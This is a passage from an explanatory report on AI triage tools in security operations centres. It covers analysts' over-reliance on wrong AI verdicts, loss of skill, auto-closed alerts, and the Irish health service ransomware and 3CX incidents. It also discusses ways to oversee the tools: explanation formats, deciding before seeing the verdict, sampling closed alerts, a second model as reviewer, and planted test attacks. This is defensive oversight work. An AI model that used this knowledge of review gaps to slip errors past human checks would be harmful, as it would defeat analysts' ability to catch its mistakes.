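A majority wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense when a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted investigation, but it adds work for analysts. The imaginary aid from the first section finds nine of ten attacks and raises 99 false alarms in 1,000 alerts. If a more cautious setting found the tenth attack but doubled the false alarms, analysts would have to investigate 99 more harmless alerts to catch one more attack. They might then start dismissing malicious verdicts too, which would cancel out the benefit.

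### Whether analysts lose skill, or never gain it

Several interviewees thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, although many practitioners consider these tools most helpful to juniors. If juniors become experts by doing the work that the tool now does, a SOC could eventually run out of people able to supervise the tool. One analyst interviewed compared this to the decline in map reading, and feared a generation of staff who couldn't work without the models.

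*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies a point from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* to security staff. Bainbridge observed that the people then supervising automated systems had learned their skills by doing the job manually, and that later operators couldn't be expected to have those skills. Many people in the Reddit study also expected AI to reduce the number of repetitive entry-level jobs, which would leave fewer places to learn.

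All of this is only a prediction for SOCs. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to test analysts without the tool after they had used it for some time, and compare them with similar analysts who hadn't used it. The university study, the eSentire study and the interviews didn't do this. One of the university's heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", but that could mean either that they prefer to use it or that they can't work without it. Tariq and colleagues found that non-experts did better at security tasks with an assistant's help, but this doesn't show how well they would do without it months later.

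The best-known field measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for bowel growths that may become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, a relative fall of about a fifth that looks like a loss of skill.

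*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists serious objections to that reading. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent looking. Two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, showed no significant fall, which would be surprising if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this type of AI didn't improve detection. The result is still a good reason to test for skill loss in SOCs, though it can't reliably be used to estimate how large that loss might be.

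Whether it would happen in a SOC probably depends on which part of the work the tool takes over. Banstola and colleagues designed the companion to gather the evidence and leave the decision to the analyst, reasoning that analysts spend most of their time copying values between systems. Copying takes little practice, but choosing which records to compare is a skill, and in the Moosmann study the best analysts did this and the worst didn't. A newcomer who has only read finished reports may not notice that one lacks a search of the clerk's recent sign-ins.

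Such a loss would matter most when the tool is wrong. If out-of-practice analysts caught fewer of the attacks that the tool labels benign, the tool would need higher recall to keep total misses from rising.

The tools may also teach analysts. An analyst who asks what a command does and reads the answer carefully could learn to read the next one unaided. In the interviews, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said an AI training assistant had made bringing in new staff much faster. The assistant writes exercises for different skills and levels, so people can't just memorise old questions. This is one manager's account of a system the company chose to build, but it shows that AI could increase juniors' practice as well as reduce it.

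A SOC that hires students every year could find out which effect is larger by randomly assigning recruits to work with or without the companion for their first six months. It could then test both groups, without AI, on the same past cases with known answers.

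## Alerts the tool closes and alerts nobody opens

Analysts can't overrule a wrong verdict on an alert they never open. When alerts arrive at a SOC faster than people can read them, an attack can sit in the queue unseen however skilled the analysts are. An AI that wrongly dismisses some attacks may still reduce the number missed overall if it moves other attacks up the queue that nobody would have reached. Whether it does depends on how many alerts go unopened and on what the tool does with the ones it judges harmless.

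### How many alerts go unopened

Most of the figures come from vendors. Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts, surveyed 282 security leaders in 2025. *AI Becomes the New Backbone of Security Operations, But Challenges Remain* (Doyle, 2025) reports that the average company gets close to 1,000 alerts a day, that 40% of them never get a full investigation, and that some of those turn out to be critical.

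SecurityWeek's *AI Emerges as the Hope—and Risk—for Overloaded SOCs* gives the same 40%, probably from the same survey, but describes these alerts as never investigated. An analyst might open an alert, recognise the nightly backup and close it without a full investigation. The share that nobody opens could therefore be well below 40%.

The Hacker News (2025), also citing a vendor survey, reports that a full investigation takes 70 minutes on average and that 56 minutes pass before anyone acts on an alert. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the others, because a company that fully investigated 600 alerts a day at 70 minutes each would need 700 hours a day, or about 88 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Few companies employ that many, so some respondents were probably guessing or counting investigations that software had done.

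*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a SANS paper, cites the 2025 SANS survey's finding that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace with their alerts. Its abstract also states, without giving a source, that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

A SOC could measure the problem from its own records. Ndichu and colleagues define the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which no analyst has made a decision. Counting only analysts' decisions is important because if the tool's closures also counted, the rate could fall to zero without anyone reading more alerts.

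Many SOCs probably don't properly investigate a large share of their alerts, but 40% is a rough estimate from a company with a commercial interest. The surveys also don't show how many of the neglected alerts were attacks, which matters more than the total number neglected.

### A thousand alerts and time for 400

Suppose again that 1,000 alerts arrive and ten are real attacks, but the team has time to open only 400. The AI has 90% recall and wrongly flags 10% of harmless alerts, so it labels 108 alerts malicious, nine of them correctly. Endpoint figures are lacking, so the analysts' miss rates come from Microsoft's phishing trial. They are 18% without AI, 12% when the tool correctly labels an attack malicious, and 46% when it wrongly labels one benign.

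If analysts open alerts in random order without AI, the 400 they open include, on average, four of the ten attacks. They recognise 82% of those, so they find 3.3 attacks and miss 6.7.

With AI ranking, analysts open the 108 flagged alerts first and recognise, on average, 7.9 of the nine attacks among them. They then have time for 292 of the other 892 alerts, so they have about a one-in-three chance of opening the alert for the tenth attack and a 54% chance of recognising the attack if they do. In total, they miss an average of 1.9 of the ten attacks.

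With **AI ranking and automatic closure**, the tool closes the 892 alerts it labels benign. Analysts find the same 7.9 attacks among the flagged alerts, miss 2.1, and have time left over.

The AI does very well here compared with random order, but that is a weak baseline because most SOCs already open the most severe alerts first. The table also includes a team whose severity ratings put seven of the ten attacks among the first 400 alerts, and an AI with only 60% recall.

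| Attacks missed, of 10 | AI with 90% recall | AI with 60% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, no AI | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Severity order, no AI | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| AI ranking | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| AI ranking with automatic closure | 2.1 | 4.7 |

With the weaker AI, ranking alerts is still slightly better than sorting them by severity, but closing them automatically is worse. The tool now labels four attacks benign, and once it closes those alerts, an analyst with time left over can no longer find them.

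Automatic closure misses fewer attacks than the team's existing order when:

recall × 0.88 > share of attacks within reach × 0.82

The share within reach is the proportion of attacks whose alerts the team currently has time to open. If the team can open everything, the tool needs a recall of about 93%, as in the phishing trial. The required recall falls to 65% if 70% of attacks are within reach, and to 37% if 40% are. A tool with 81% recall, like Guided Response in its best region, would therefore reduce missed intrusions if the team currently reaches fewer than about 87% of attacks and increase them if it reaches more, so the same product could help an overloaded SOC and harm a well-staffed one.

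Ranking never does worse than closure in this example, and the two tie when the team has time only for the flagged alerts. Closure can do better only if analysts make better use of the time it frees. Opening 292 alerts labelled benign finds 0.18 of an attack on average. Analysts could match that by spending the time on the flagged alerts instead and lowering their miss rate there from 12% to 10%. That seems achievable, because they would have nearly four times as long for each flagged alert. But a team can do the same without closure by working through only the flagged alerts and leaving the rest open, so that Defender can still merge them with later alerts from the same attack.

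The AI also has to be selective. If it flagged half of the harmless alerts, it would flag 504 alerts in total, more than the team could open, and the alerts for about two of the nine attacks it had recognised would go unopened.

The example treats each attack as a single alert, which probably makes automatic closure look better than it is. Suppose an intrusion triggers three alerts. A team that opens 40% of its alerts at random has a 78% chance of opening at least one of them (1 − 0.6³). A tool that wrongly closes the first alert as ordinary work is likely to close the other two as well, because they involve the same user, program and server. Ndichu and colleagues warn that sophisticated attackers can exploit the blind spots overloaded analysts create when they suppress whole classes of alert or skim by severity. The same must be true of a tool that always closes the same kinds of alert,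 because attackers can learn what it closes.

### How an alert closes without a person

Unlike ranking, suppression keeps an alert out of the queue. According to SecurityWeek, 57% of companies suppress detection rules to reduce the workload, a figure that probably also comes from Prophet. Suppressing a rule hides every later event that matches it, including an attack.

Tools can also close alerts one at a time. Reed (2023), writing for IBM, claims that AI automates more than 70% of alert closures in the company's managed security service, using models trained on how analysts responded to earlier alerts. Like Microsoft's 80% for its Triage Agent, this figure doesn't show how many closures were right. A model trained this way can also reproduce analysts' bad habits, as Guided Response can.

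In Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which is the EDR part of Defender XDR, most of the work happens in an automated investigation:

1. An alert starts an investigation on the machine. SecurityWeek lists the things it inspects as files, processes, services and registry keys (Windows settings). Defender can't do this for every alert, and Microsoft's *Details and results of an automated investigation* explains that people must investigate those it marks "Unsupported alert type".
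2. Defender classifies each item as malicious, suspicious or clean.
3. Related alerts that arrive in the meantime join the investigation. If an affected item turns up elsewhere, Microsoft says, the investigation expands to include it and repeats the process.
4. Defender creates an action to contain or remove each malicious item.
5. Depending on the customer's settings, it either carries out the action or waits for someone to approve it.

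Customers choose an automation level for each group of machines. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, in its 2024 version, describes five:

| Automation level | Who approves the removal of a malicious file |
|---|---|
| Full | Nobody |
| Semi, all folders | A person, always |
| Semi, core folders | A person, if the file is in an operating system folder |
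| Semi, non-temporary folders | A person, unless the file is in a temporary folder |
| None | No automated investigation runs |

Full automation is the default for organisations that joined on or after 16 August 2020 and haven't defined their own groups. Older customers started with a setting that required approval for all folders, but israelcohen (2021) announced in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that those who had opted into preview features would also move to full automation.

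If nobody approves an action within seven days, Defender treats it as rejected. In a SOC that can't keep up with its alerts, the approvals can become a second queue that nobody opens, and the malicious file stays where it is. Microsoft reports that customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware removed than customers with lower levels of automation. The customers chose their own settings, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but expired approvals could easily account for part of the gap. That would be a good reason to use full automation for files that are clearly malicious. But the figure covers only malware that Defender recognised, not the attacks it missed.

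Microsoft notes that even at a semi-automatic level, Defender's automatic attack disruption feature can contain an attack in progress without manual approval. Customers who don't want this must exclude the machines concerned. Microsoft's *Configure automated investigation and remediation capabilities* also includes a separate setting, "Automatically resolve alerts". A team could therefore insist on approving every file removal and still let the tool close alerts.

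The approval levels protect customers mainly against false alarms. If Defender wrongly classifies the finance macro as malicious, a person can reject the action or undo it afterwards. But when it marks the clerk's malicious invoice as clean, there is no action to approve, so even the strictest level doesn't reveal the mistake.

### When "remediated" ends the inquiry

A tool can also detect an attack, deal with part of it and leave analysts with the impression that it's over. Suppose Defender finds the program that the clerk's invoice downloaded, removes it and marks it as remediated. That status is correct for the file, but if the program had already stolen the clerk's passwords, the attacker no longer needs the laptop. An analyst who takes "remediated" to mean the whole incident is over will close it without checking the clerk's accounts.

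To tell whether an attacker has gone, the analyst has to find out how the file got there, what it did before the tool removed it, and which accounts and machines it could have reached. The status includes none of this information, but it makes finding out seem less urgent.

In two well-documented incidents, people discounted correct endpoint alerts, in one case largely because of a status and in the other because of a label. Neither incident involved AI-written guidance, so they are evidence only about how people treat a security tool's reports.

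### Ireland's health service, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services. In May 2021, criminals encrypted much of its computer network with Conti ransomware. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned, describes eight weeks of missed opportunities to stop them.

Much like the clerk's, the attack began when an employee opened a malicious Excel file on 18 March. On 31 March, antivirus software on that computer detected Cobalt Strike, a program for controlling other people's machines, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords. Ransomware groups commonly use both. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the commands without blocking them.

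On 7 May the attacker reached the HSE's servers, and the antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six of them. Nobody at the HSE picked up these alerts until an outside security provider pointed them out on 12 May. The provider asked for a full scan, which HSE staff ran that day. On 13 May the provider sent an email with the subject "Threat not handled", reporting threats that the software had failed to deal with on at least 16 systems. The HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. The ransomware ran at about 1 a.m. on 14 May.

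The status in that email was accurate and alarming, but the staff treated the alerts as faults in individual machines. PwC blames this on a lack of expertise and the absence of a process for responding to an attack. The HSE had about 15 people in security roles for more than 70,000 devices, and no team that could monitor and investigate alerts effectively. Ranking the alerts better would have achieved little without someone to read them.

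A misleading status did more harm at one of the hospitals, which PwC calls Hospital C. On 10 May, its antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on two systems but failed to quarantine the files. The hospital had noticed suspicious activity on a domain controller, a server that manages a network's accounts, and asked its security provider whether to worry. The provider replied that the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, so "the risk is low here". The hospital didn't investigate, and the ransomware hit it four days later.

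The provider was wrong about the files, but the advice would have been poor even if the software had removed them. Somebody had to gain access to the domain controller to put Cobalt Strike there, and would still have had that access after one program was removed.

Hospital A responded differently from Hospital C. Although its antivirus software had detected and deleted the attacker's malware on several systems, it brought in outside investigators, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. The attacker had already looked through files there, but Hospital A escaped the encryption. At the Department of Health, which also acted on a warning, investigators installed EDR on most systems the day before the attack, and the EDR software blocked nearly all of the ransomware.

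Hospital A also warned the HSE, which investigated and concluded that the hospital was attacking the HSE rather than the other way round. Nobody connected the warning with the antivirus alerts. PwC thinks the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded as Hospital A and the Department did. HSE management estimated that 80% of the IT environment was encrypted, and recovery took more than four months.

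The case is evidence for automation as well as against it. If the software on the first computer had blocked Cobalt Strike instead of just recording it, the attacker would at least have had a harder time. Waiting for a person's approval would have been no safeguard in May, because under Defender's seven-day rule, an action that needed approval on 7 May would have expired on 14 May, the day of the attack.

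### 3CX, 2023

In 2023, attackers inserted malicious code into the official version of 3CX's internet phone app. 3CX had more than 600,000 customers at the time. From 22 March, SentinelOne saw a spike in alerts about the app's behaviour. SentinelOne says its software stopped the infected installers from running and quarantined them.

On the same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether others were getting these alerts. According to Goodin's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (2023), many users decided they were false positives, while 3CX's support team knew of the problem and did nothing for a week. Support staff told customers to take it up with SentinelOne themselves. One customer replied that 3CX was the obvious company to do that, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*.

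3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said that his team had checked the app on VirusTotal twice, a few days apart, and found no threat either time, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* reports that he also told reporters that security products flagged the app quite often. On 29 March, CrowdStrike announced that the genuine, digitally signed app was behaving maliciously, and that in a few cases an attacker was operating the infected machine by hand. CrowdStrike suspected a group linked to North Korea.

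Galea's reasons had some merit. Most earlier alerts about the app had presumably been false, and a valid signature and a clean VirusTotal result usually count in a program's favour. But the signature showed only that the file came from 3CX, and VirusTotal mostly shows whether scanners already recognise a file as malicious. Neither check could explain the app's behaviour, which was what the alerts were about. The sudden rise in alerts across many customers was also new evidence, and 3CX was better placed than any single customer to see it.

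Labelling the 3CX alerts "false positives" did more damage than closing a single alert would have. Fortinet reports that many organisations set up exceptions, which make a security tool ignore a program. If the tool had been blocking the 3CX app, an exception could let the malicious code run and suppress later alerts. Elastic advised customers not to make exceptions for 3CX alerts about code injected into running programs, whichever security product they used.

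For a week in March 2023, many of the people best placed to judge the 3CX alerts called them false positives. A recommender that learns from analysts' grades, as Guided Response does, could have spread that mistake further.

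## Displays and procedures that make analysts check

A wrong label spreads until someone checks it against the evidence. Some proposed remedies change the analyst's display, for example how it explains a verdict or when the verdict appears. Others are team routines, such as reviewing a sample of closed alerts. Researchers have tried few of these remedies on security analysts. Most of the evidence comes from doctors, online workers and simulations, and some remedies are only recommendations.

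### Four ways to explain a verdict

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation in a mock alert dashboard:

- bars showing the model's confidence;
- two or three sentences of written reasons;
- counterfactuals, which state what would change the recommendation (for example, that the alert would have a lower priority if the source address weren't on a list of known threats);
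- a hybrid, with a confidence bar and written reasons one click away.

Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 alerts, four in each format.

| | Confidence bars | Written reasons | Counterfactuals | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 21.2 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
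| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Counterfactuals and the hybrid produced significantly more correct judgements than the other two formats, and took at most five seconds longer per alert. The difference between counterfactuals and the hybrid wasn't significant.

Every participant had AI help, so the experiment can't show whether any format is better than working alone. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the recommendations were right, or how many of the errors were missed attacks. If the recommendations were mostly right, a format could raise accuracy just by getting people to follow them. Trust in the AI rose in the same order as accuracy, from 54 out of 100 with confidence bars to 78 with the hybrid, which fits that explanation. Twenty seconds is too short to decode a command and look up a machine's owner, so participants were judging what was already on the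 screen.

Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, while several professionals hesitated to trust loosely worded text. Rajhans still recommends written reasons as the main format for junior analysts, with counterfactuals as a second step, although the results seem to favour the reverse.

A good counterfactual helps the analyst see which check matters. If the AI labels the clerk's invoice benign and explains, "This matches the finance macro," the analyst has a reason to stop. An analyst who instead reads "The verdict would be malicious if the command downloaded a program" has a reason to decode the command. This only works if the AI picks the right condition.

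Analysts may not ask for the format that helps them most. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24. During triage, the interviewees wanted short summaries, indicators of compromise and next steps, and mostly skipped long explanations and uncertainty figures. They were willing to accept output from less accurate models if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, but a wrong verdict can also come with such an explanation.

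Rastogi and colleagues propose a system that gives first-tier analysts a brief explanation of each alert and adds detail if the alert is escalated. This would save time, but intrusions are often missed because the alert is never escalated, and in those cases no one sees the added detail. In a pilot, average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. The paper doesn't report the number of participants or the accuracy of their verdicts. Trust that matches the model's confidence is also harmful when the model is confident but wrong.

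*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, that may show when explanations work. In these experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. By that standard, the decoded command explains the clerk's alert better than a written paragraph would.

### Confidence and the cost of being wrong

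A tool's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. If a calibrated tool gives each of 100 alerts a 10% chance of being an attack, about ten of them will be attacks. But Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) argue in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* that analysts also need to know how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Suppose that missing an attack costs ten times as much as investigating a harmless alert. Closing an alert with a 10% chance of being an attack then costs 1 on average (0.1 × 10), while investigating it costs 0.9 (0.9 × 1). The analyst should investigate, even though the screen might read "90% benign". In general, investigating is cheaper when the probability of an attack is above this threshold:

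threshold = F ÷ (F + M)

F is the cost of investigating a harmless alert and M is the cost of missing an attack. If M is ten times F, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9.1%.

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a wasted investigation, an analyst shouldn't open even the malicious verdicts of the imaginary aid from the first section, because only about 8% of them are right. Few security teams would accept that, presumably because they think a missed attack costs far more. At 100 to one, the threshold is about 1%, and the malicious verdicts are well worth opening. The benign verdicts, of which one in 892 is wrong, are worth opening only if the ratio is more than 891 to one, as it might be on a domain controller.

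Chowdhury and Tanvir report very large benefits from a display based on this threshold, but they simulated the analyst by applying a fixed rule for each display to a public dataset of labelled network traffic. The simulated analyst escalated alerts that scored at least 50% with a plain label, 70% with a raw confidence score, and 9.1% with a calibrated score and a recommendation. For one of the two models they tested, switching from the plain label to the calibrated score and recommendation cut missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 but raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007.

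This shows that a lower cutoff catches more attacks, which would be true whatever was on the screen. The simulation assumes that analysts always follow the recommendation and that, when they see a raw score, they escalate only alerts scoring above 70%. The recommended display also has a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, but the rule can't have affected the results because it applies to scores between 45% and 55%, which were already above the 9.1% cutoff. The paper outlines a study with 40 people, which the researchers leave for future work.

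Experiments on showing people an AI's confidence give mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites one, outside security, in which a confidence score helped people trust a model to the right degree. In another, described below, a notice that the AI was unsure gave no significant benefit over an explanation alone. Of Rajhans's four formats, participants were least accurate with confidence bars, and 42% said they glanced at the bars but rarely looked at the details. The analysts in Bono's phishing trial knew that one benign verdict in 20 was wrong, yet 46% of them missed the malicious email that had been labelled benign. A calibrated score may therefore be more useful for choosing which alerts an analyst has to open than as a number on the screen.

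### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think about the evidence before they see the AI's answer, or at least before they can accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this on 199 online workers, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time.

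The researchers tried three kinds of forcing. Some people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, other people either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

| Found the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
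|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, and it didn't make them less accurate overall. Its three versions didn't differ significantly. People who answered first presumably started out about as accurate as those without AI, so if they ended up near 27%, many must have given up a correct answer.

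The more people trusted or liked the system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A SOC that lets its analysts vote on a display could therefore choose the one that does least to protect them from the system's errors.

Other experiments are less favourable to forcing measures. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce the AI's influence on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the randomised trial *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, a forcing tool did not measurably improve decisions that doctors made without AI, though the doctors may not have engaged with it properly. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

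Whether clinicians saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own also made little difference in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial on medical diagnosis. They scored 85% when they saw it first, 82% when they saw it second and 75% without it. The difference between seeing it first and second wasn't significant overall, but clinicians who saw it first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%. When an AI is that accurate, deciding first prevents few mistakes, and people may stick to a wrong answer of their own.

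No trial seems to have tested deciding first with SOC analysts. The closest evidence is Bono's control group, which never saw a verdict and missed only 17% of the malicious emails that the agent wrongly called benign for others. That shows the benefit of hiding a wrong verdict altogether. If deciding first recovered as much of the loss as forcing did in the meal experiment, the 46% miss rate would fall to about 33%, and the tool's break-even recall would fall from about 83% to 72%. These figures are only illustrative, because a meal is much easier to check than an alert.

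The time this adds depends on what the analyst has to do before deciding. Investigating without the AI would lose all the time that the tool saves, which was about a third at the university SOC. It would be quicker to have the AI gather the evidence but hide its verdict at first. For the clerk's alert, the analyst would see the decoded command and the recent changes to the laptop, choose "malicious" or "benign", and then see the AI's answer. If the two answers differed, the alert could go to a colleague, so that the analyst couldn't just switch to the AI's answer.

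An analyst who has to enter a first verdict on hundreds of alerts a day may start entering "benign" every time out of habit. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a trade-off in which stricter forcing functions improve decisions but make a system less pleasant to use, and too much disruption can harm performance. It would make more sense to require a first verdict only where a miss would do serious damage, such as on servers that manage accounts.

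### Evidence beside each claim

A tool can also make checking easier by attaching the raw record to each claim. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design in *Show me the evidence*. The study's 208 online workers had to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page.

Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information they had, whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak, so a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict can still mislead them.

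Where the evidence appears probably matters. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people opened one or more linked sources only 22–28% of the time. Over-reliance was still lower when links were shown, perhaps because seeing a reputable source can reassure or worry people even if they don't open it. An EDR tool could show the decoded command directly under the sentence that describes it. Analysts at the university SOC asked for something similar when they requested screenshots.

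None of this reveals an omission, because if the summary leaves out the scheduled task, there is no claim about it to check. A tool could help by listing the searches it ran, the period each one covered, and any usual search it skipped. The analyst could then see within seconds that the tool had not searched for new tasks, and run that search in perhaps a minute. Researchers still need to test this suggestion on analysts.

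### A second look at closed alerts

Better displays can't help with alerts that the tool closes by itself. To find the tool's mistakes, a team can have someone reinvestigate a random sample of those alerts. The reviewer shouldn't see the tool's verdict or explanation, since either could mislead them if it's wrong.

Reviewers may also scrutinise a verdict more or less depending on whose they think it is. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked first opinions on breast scans. The odds that they overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a colleague. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. But if the difference was due to whose opinion the radiologists thought they were checking, an AI verdict that a colleague has approved could get less scrutiny than the AI's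 verdict alone.

#### How many alerts to review

The chance that a sample of n closed alerts reveals at least one missed attack is:

chance = 1 − (1 − q × s)ⁿ

Here q is the share of closed alerts that are really attacks, and s is the share of those attacks that the reviewer recognises. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 ÷ (q × s).

The table uses a tool that closes every alert it labels benign and wrongly flags 10% of harmless alerts. The reviewer recognises 83% of attacks, as the control group did in the phishing trial.

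| Base rate of attacks | Tool misses 10% of attacks | Tool misses 20% | Tool misses 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,220 reviews | 1,610 | 810 |
| 0.1% | 32,500 | 16,200 | 8,100 |
| 0.01% | 325,000 | 162,000 | 81,000 |

At ten minutes each, the 3,220 reviews would take one analyst more than three months. If the reviewer saw the original verdict and recognised only 54% of the attacks, the number of reviews needed would rise to about 4,950. One large SOC reported a base rate of 0.01%, at which random sampling is impractical for all but the largest teams.

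A team can review fewer alerts by sampling the types most likely to include missed attacks. Suppose alerts about encoded commands make up 5% of closed alerts but contain half of the missed attacks. Missed attacks are ten times as common among them as among closed alerts overall, so about 320 reviews are enough. The team still needs to review a few of the other closed alerts at random, because its guess about which types contain the most missed attacks could be wrong.

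These reviews measure the tool's performance but catch few attacks. A team that reviews a random 5% of its closed alerts will find only about 4% of the attacks in the full set.

#### Using a second model as the reviewer

A second AI could review every closed alert, but it may also accept false information too readily. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models code to check for security flaws, along with notes from another program. With false notes that the code contained a safety check, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often searched for the check and found it. In the phishing trial, too, wrong benign verdicts changed people's answers much more than wrong malicious ones did.

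Changing the instructions didn't reliably help, and the most promising version failed when the researchers retested it on new code. Having the model check each note separately, then showing it which notes were false, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring. Another model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

The study concerns code rather than alerts, but it suggests giving a second model the telemetry and the first model's claims, one claim at a time and without the verdict. If the second model wrongly flagged 10% of harmless alerts, people would still have to recheck about 89 of the 891 alerts that the imaginary aid had closed correctly, to find at most one attack.

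### Planted test attacks

Test attacks avoid the low base rate problem because the team knows which alerts are attacks. If a tool misses 10% of them, 29 independent tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, while getting the same chance from closed alerts would take 3,220 reviews. Estimating the miss rate takes more tests. If the tool missed five of 50 attacks, its true miss rate on similar attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

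A team can run such a test by staging a harmless version of the clerk's attack on a spare laptop to see whether the tool or the analyst dismisses the alert. Or it can attach a false benign verdict to a known attack, as Bono did, to measure how often analysts catch the tool's mistakes. The second test needs a supervisor who knows about it and corrects the record afterwards, or the false verdict could end up in a model's training data.

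Bono's trial planted errors in an experiment rather than in a working SOC. Stevens and colleagues staged unannounced attacks at a working organisation, but they were testing written playbooks without AI. It is still unclear whether regular tests make analysts more careful with AI verdicts. The tests would at least give analysts feedback on what they miss, which analysts rarely get from real attacks.

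The main weakness is that a team can test only the attacks it thinks of. Testing with fifty variations of a malicious Word document shows little about whether analysts would catch an intruder who signs in with a stolen password. Analysts may also learn to recognise the tests, which would improve the results without reducing the number of real intrusions they miss.

### Training on the tool's failures

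Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, propose four "critical success factors" for reducing automation bias:

1. task-based automation;
2. process-based automation;
3. appraisal of the automation's performance;
4. training for analysts on the automated systems.

The first two factors concern what a SOC automates. Sampling and test attacks are ways to apply the third. Tilbury and Flowerday expect the four factors to produce "a beneficial balance" between analysts and automation, but a trial would be needed to show that a SOC following this recommendation misses fewer attacks.

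General warnings probably aren't enough. *To Trust or to Think* cites medical research in which measures at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. Banstola and colleagues briefed analysts on the companion's limitations before they used it, but had no unbriefed group for comparison.

Training on particular failures is more promising, because analysts can learn from it what to do. A general warning that the AI sometimes makes mistakes applies equally to every alert, but an analyst who knows that the AI doesn't search the clerk's sign-in records knows to open them. A team could collect examples of such failures from its own reviews and test attacks, which would take each analyst perhaps an hour a month. It would have to update the examples whenever the vendor changed the model, since analysts could otherwise check for an old mistake and overlook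 a new one.
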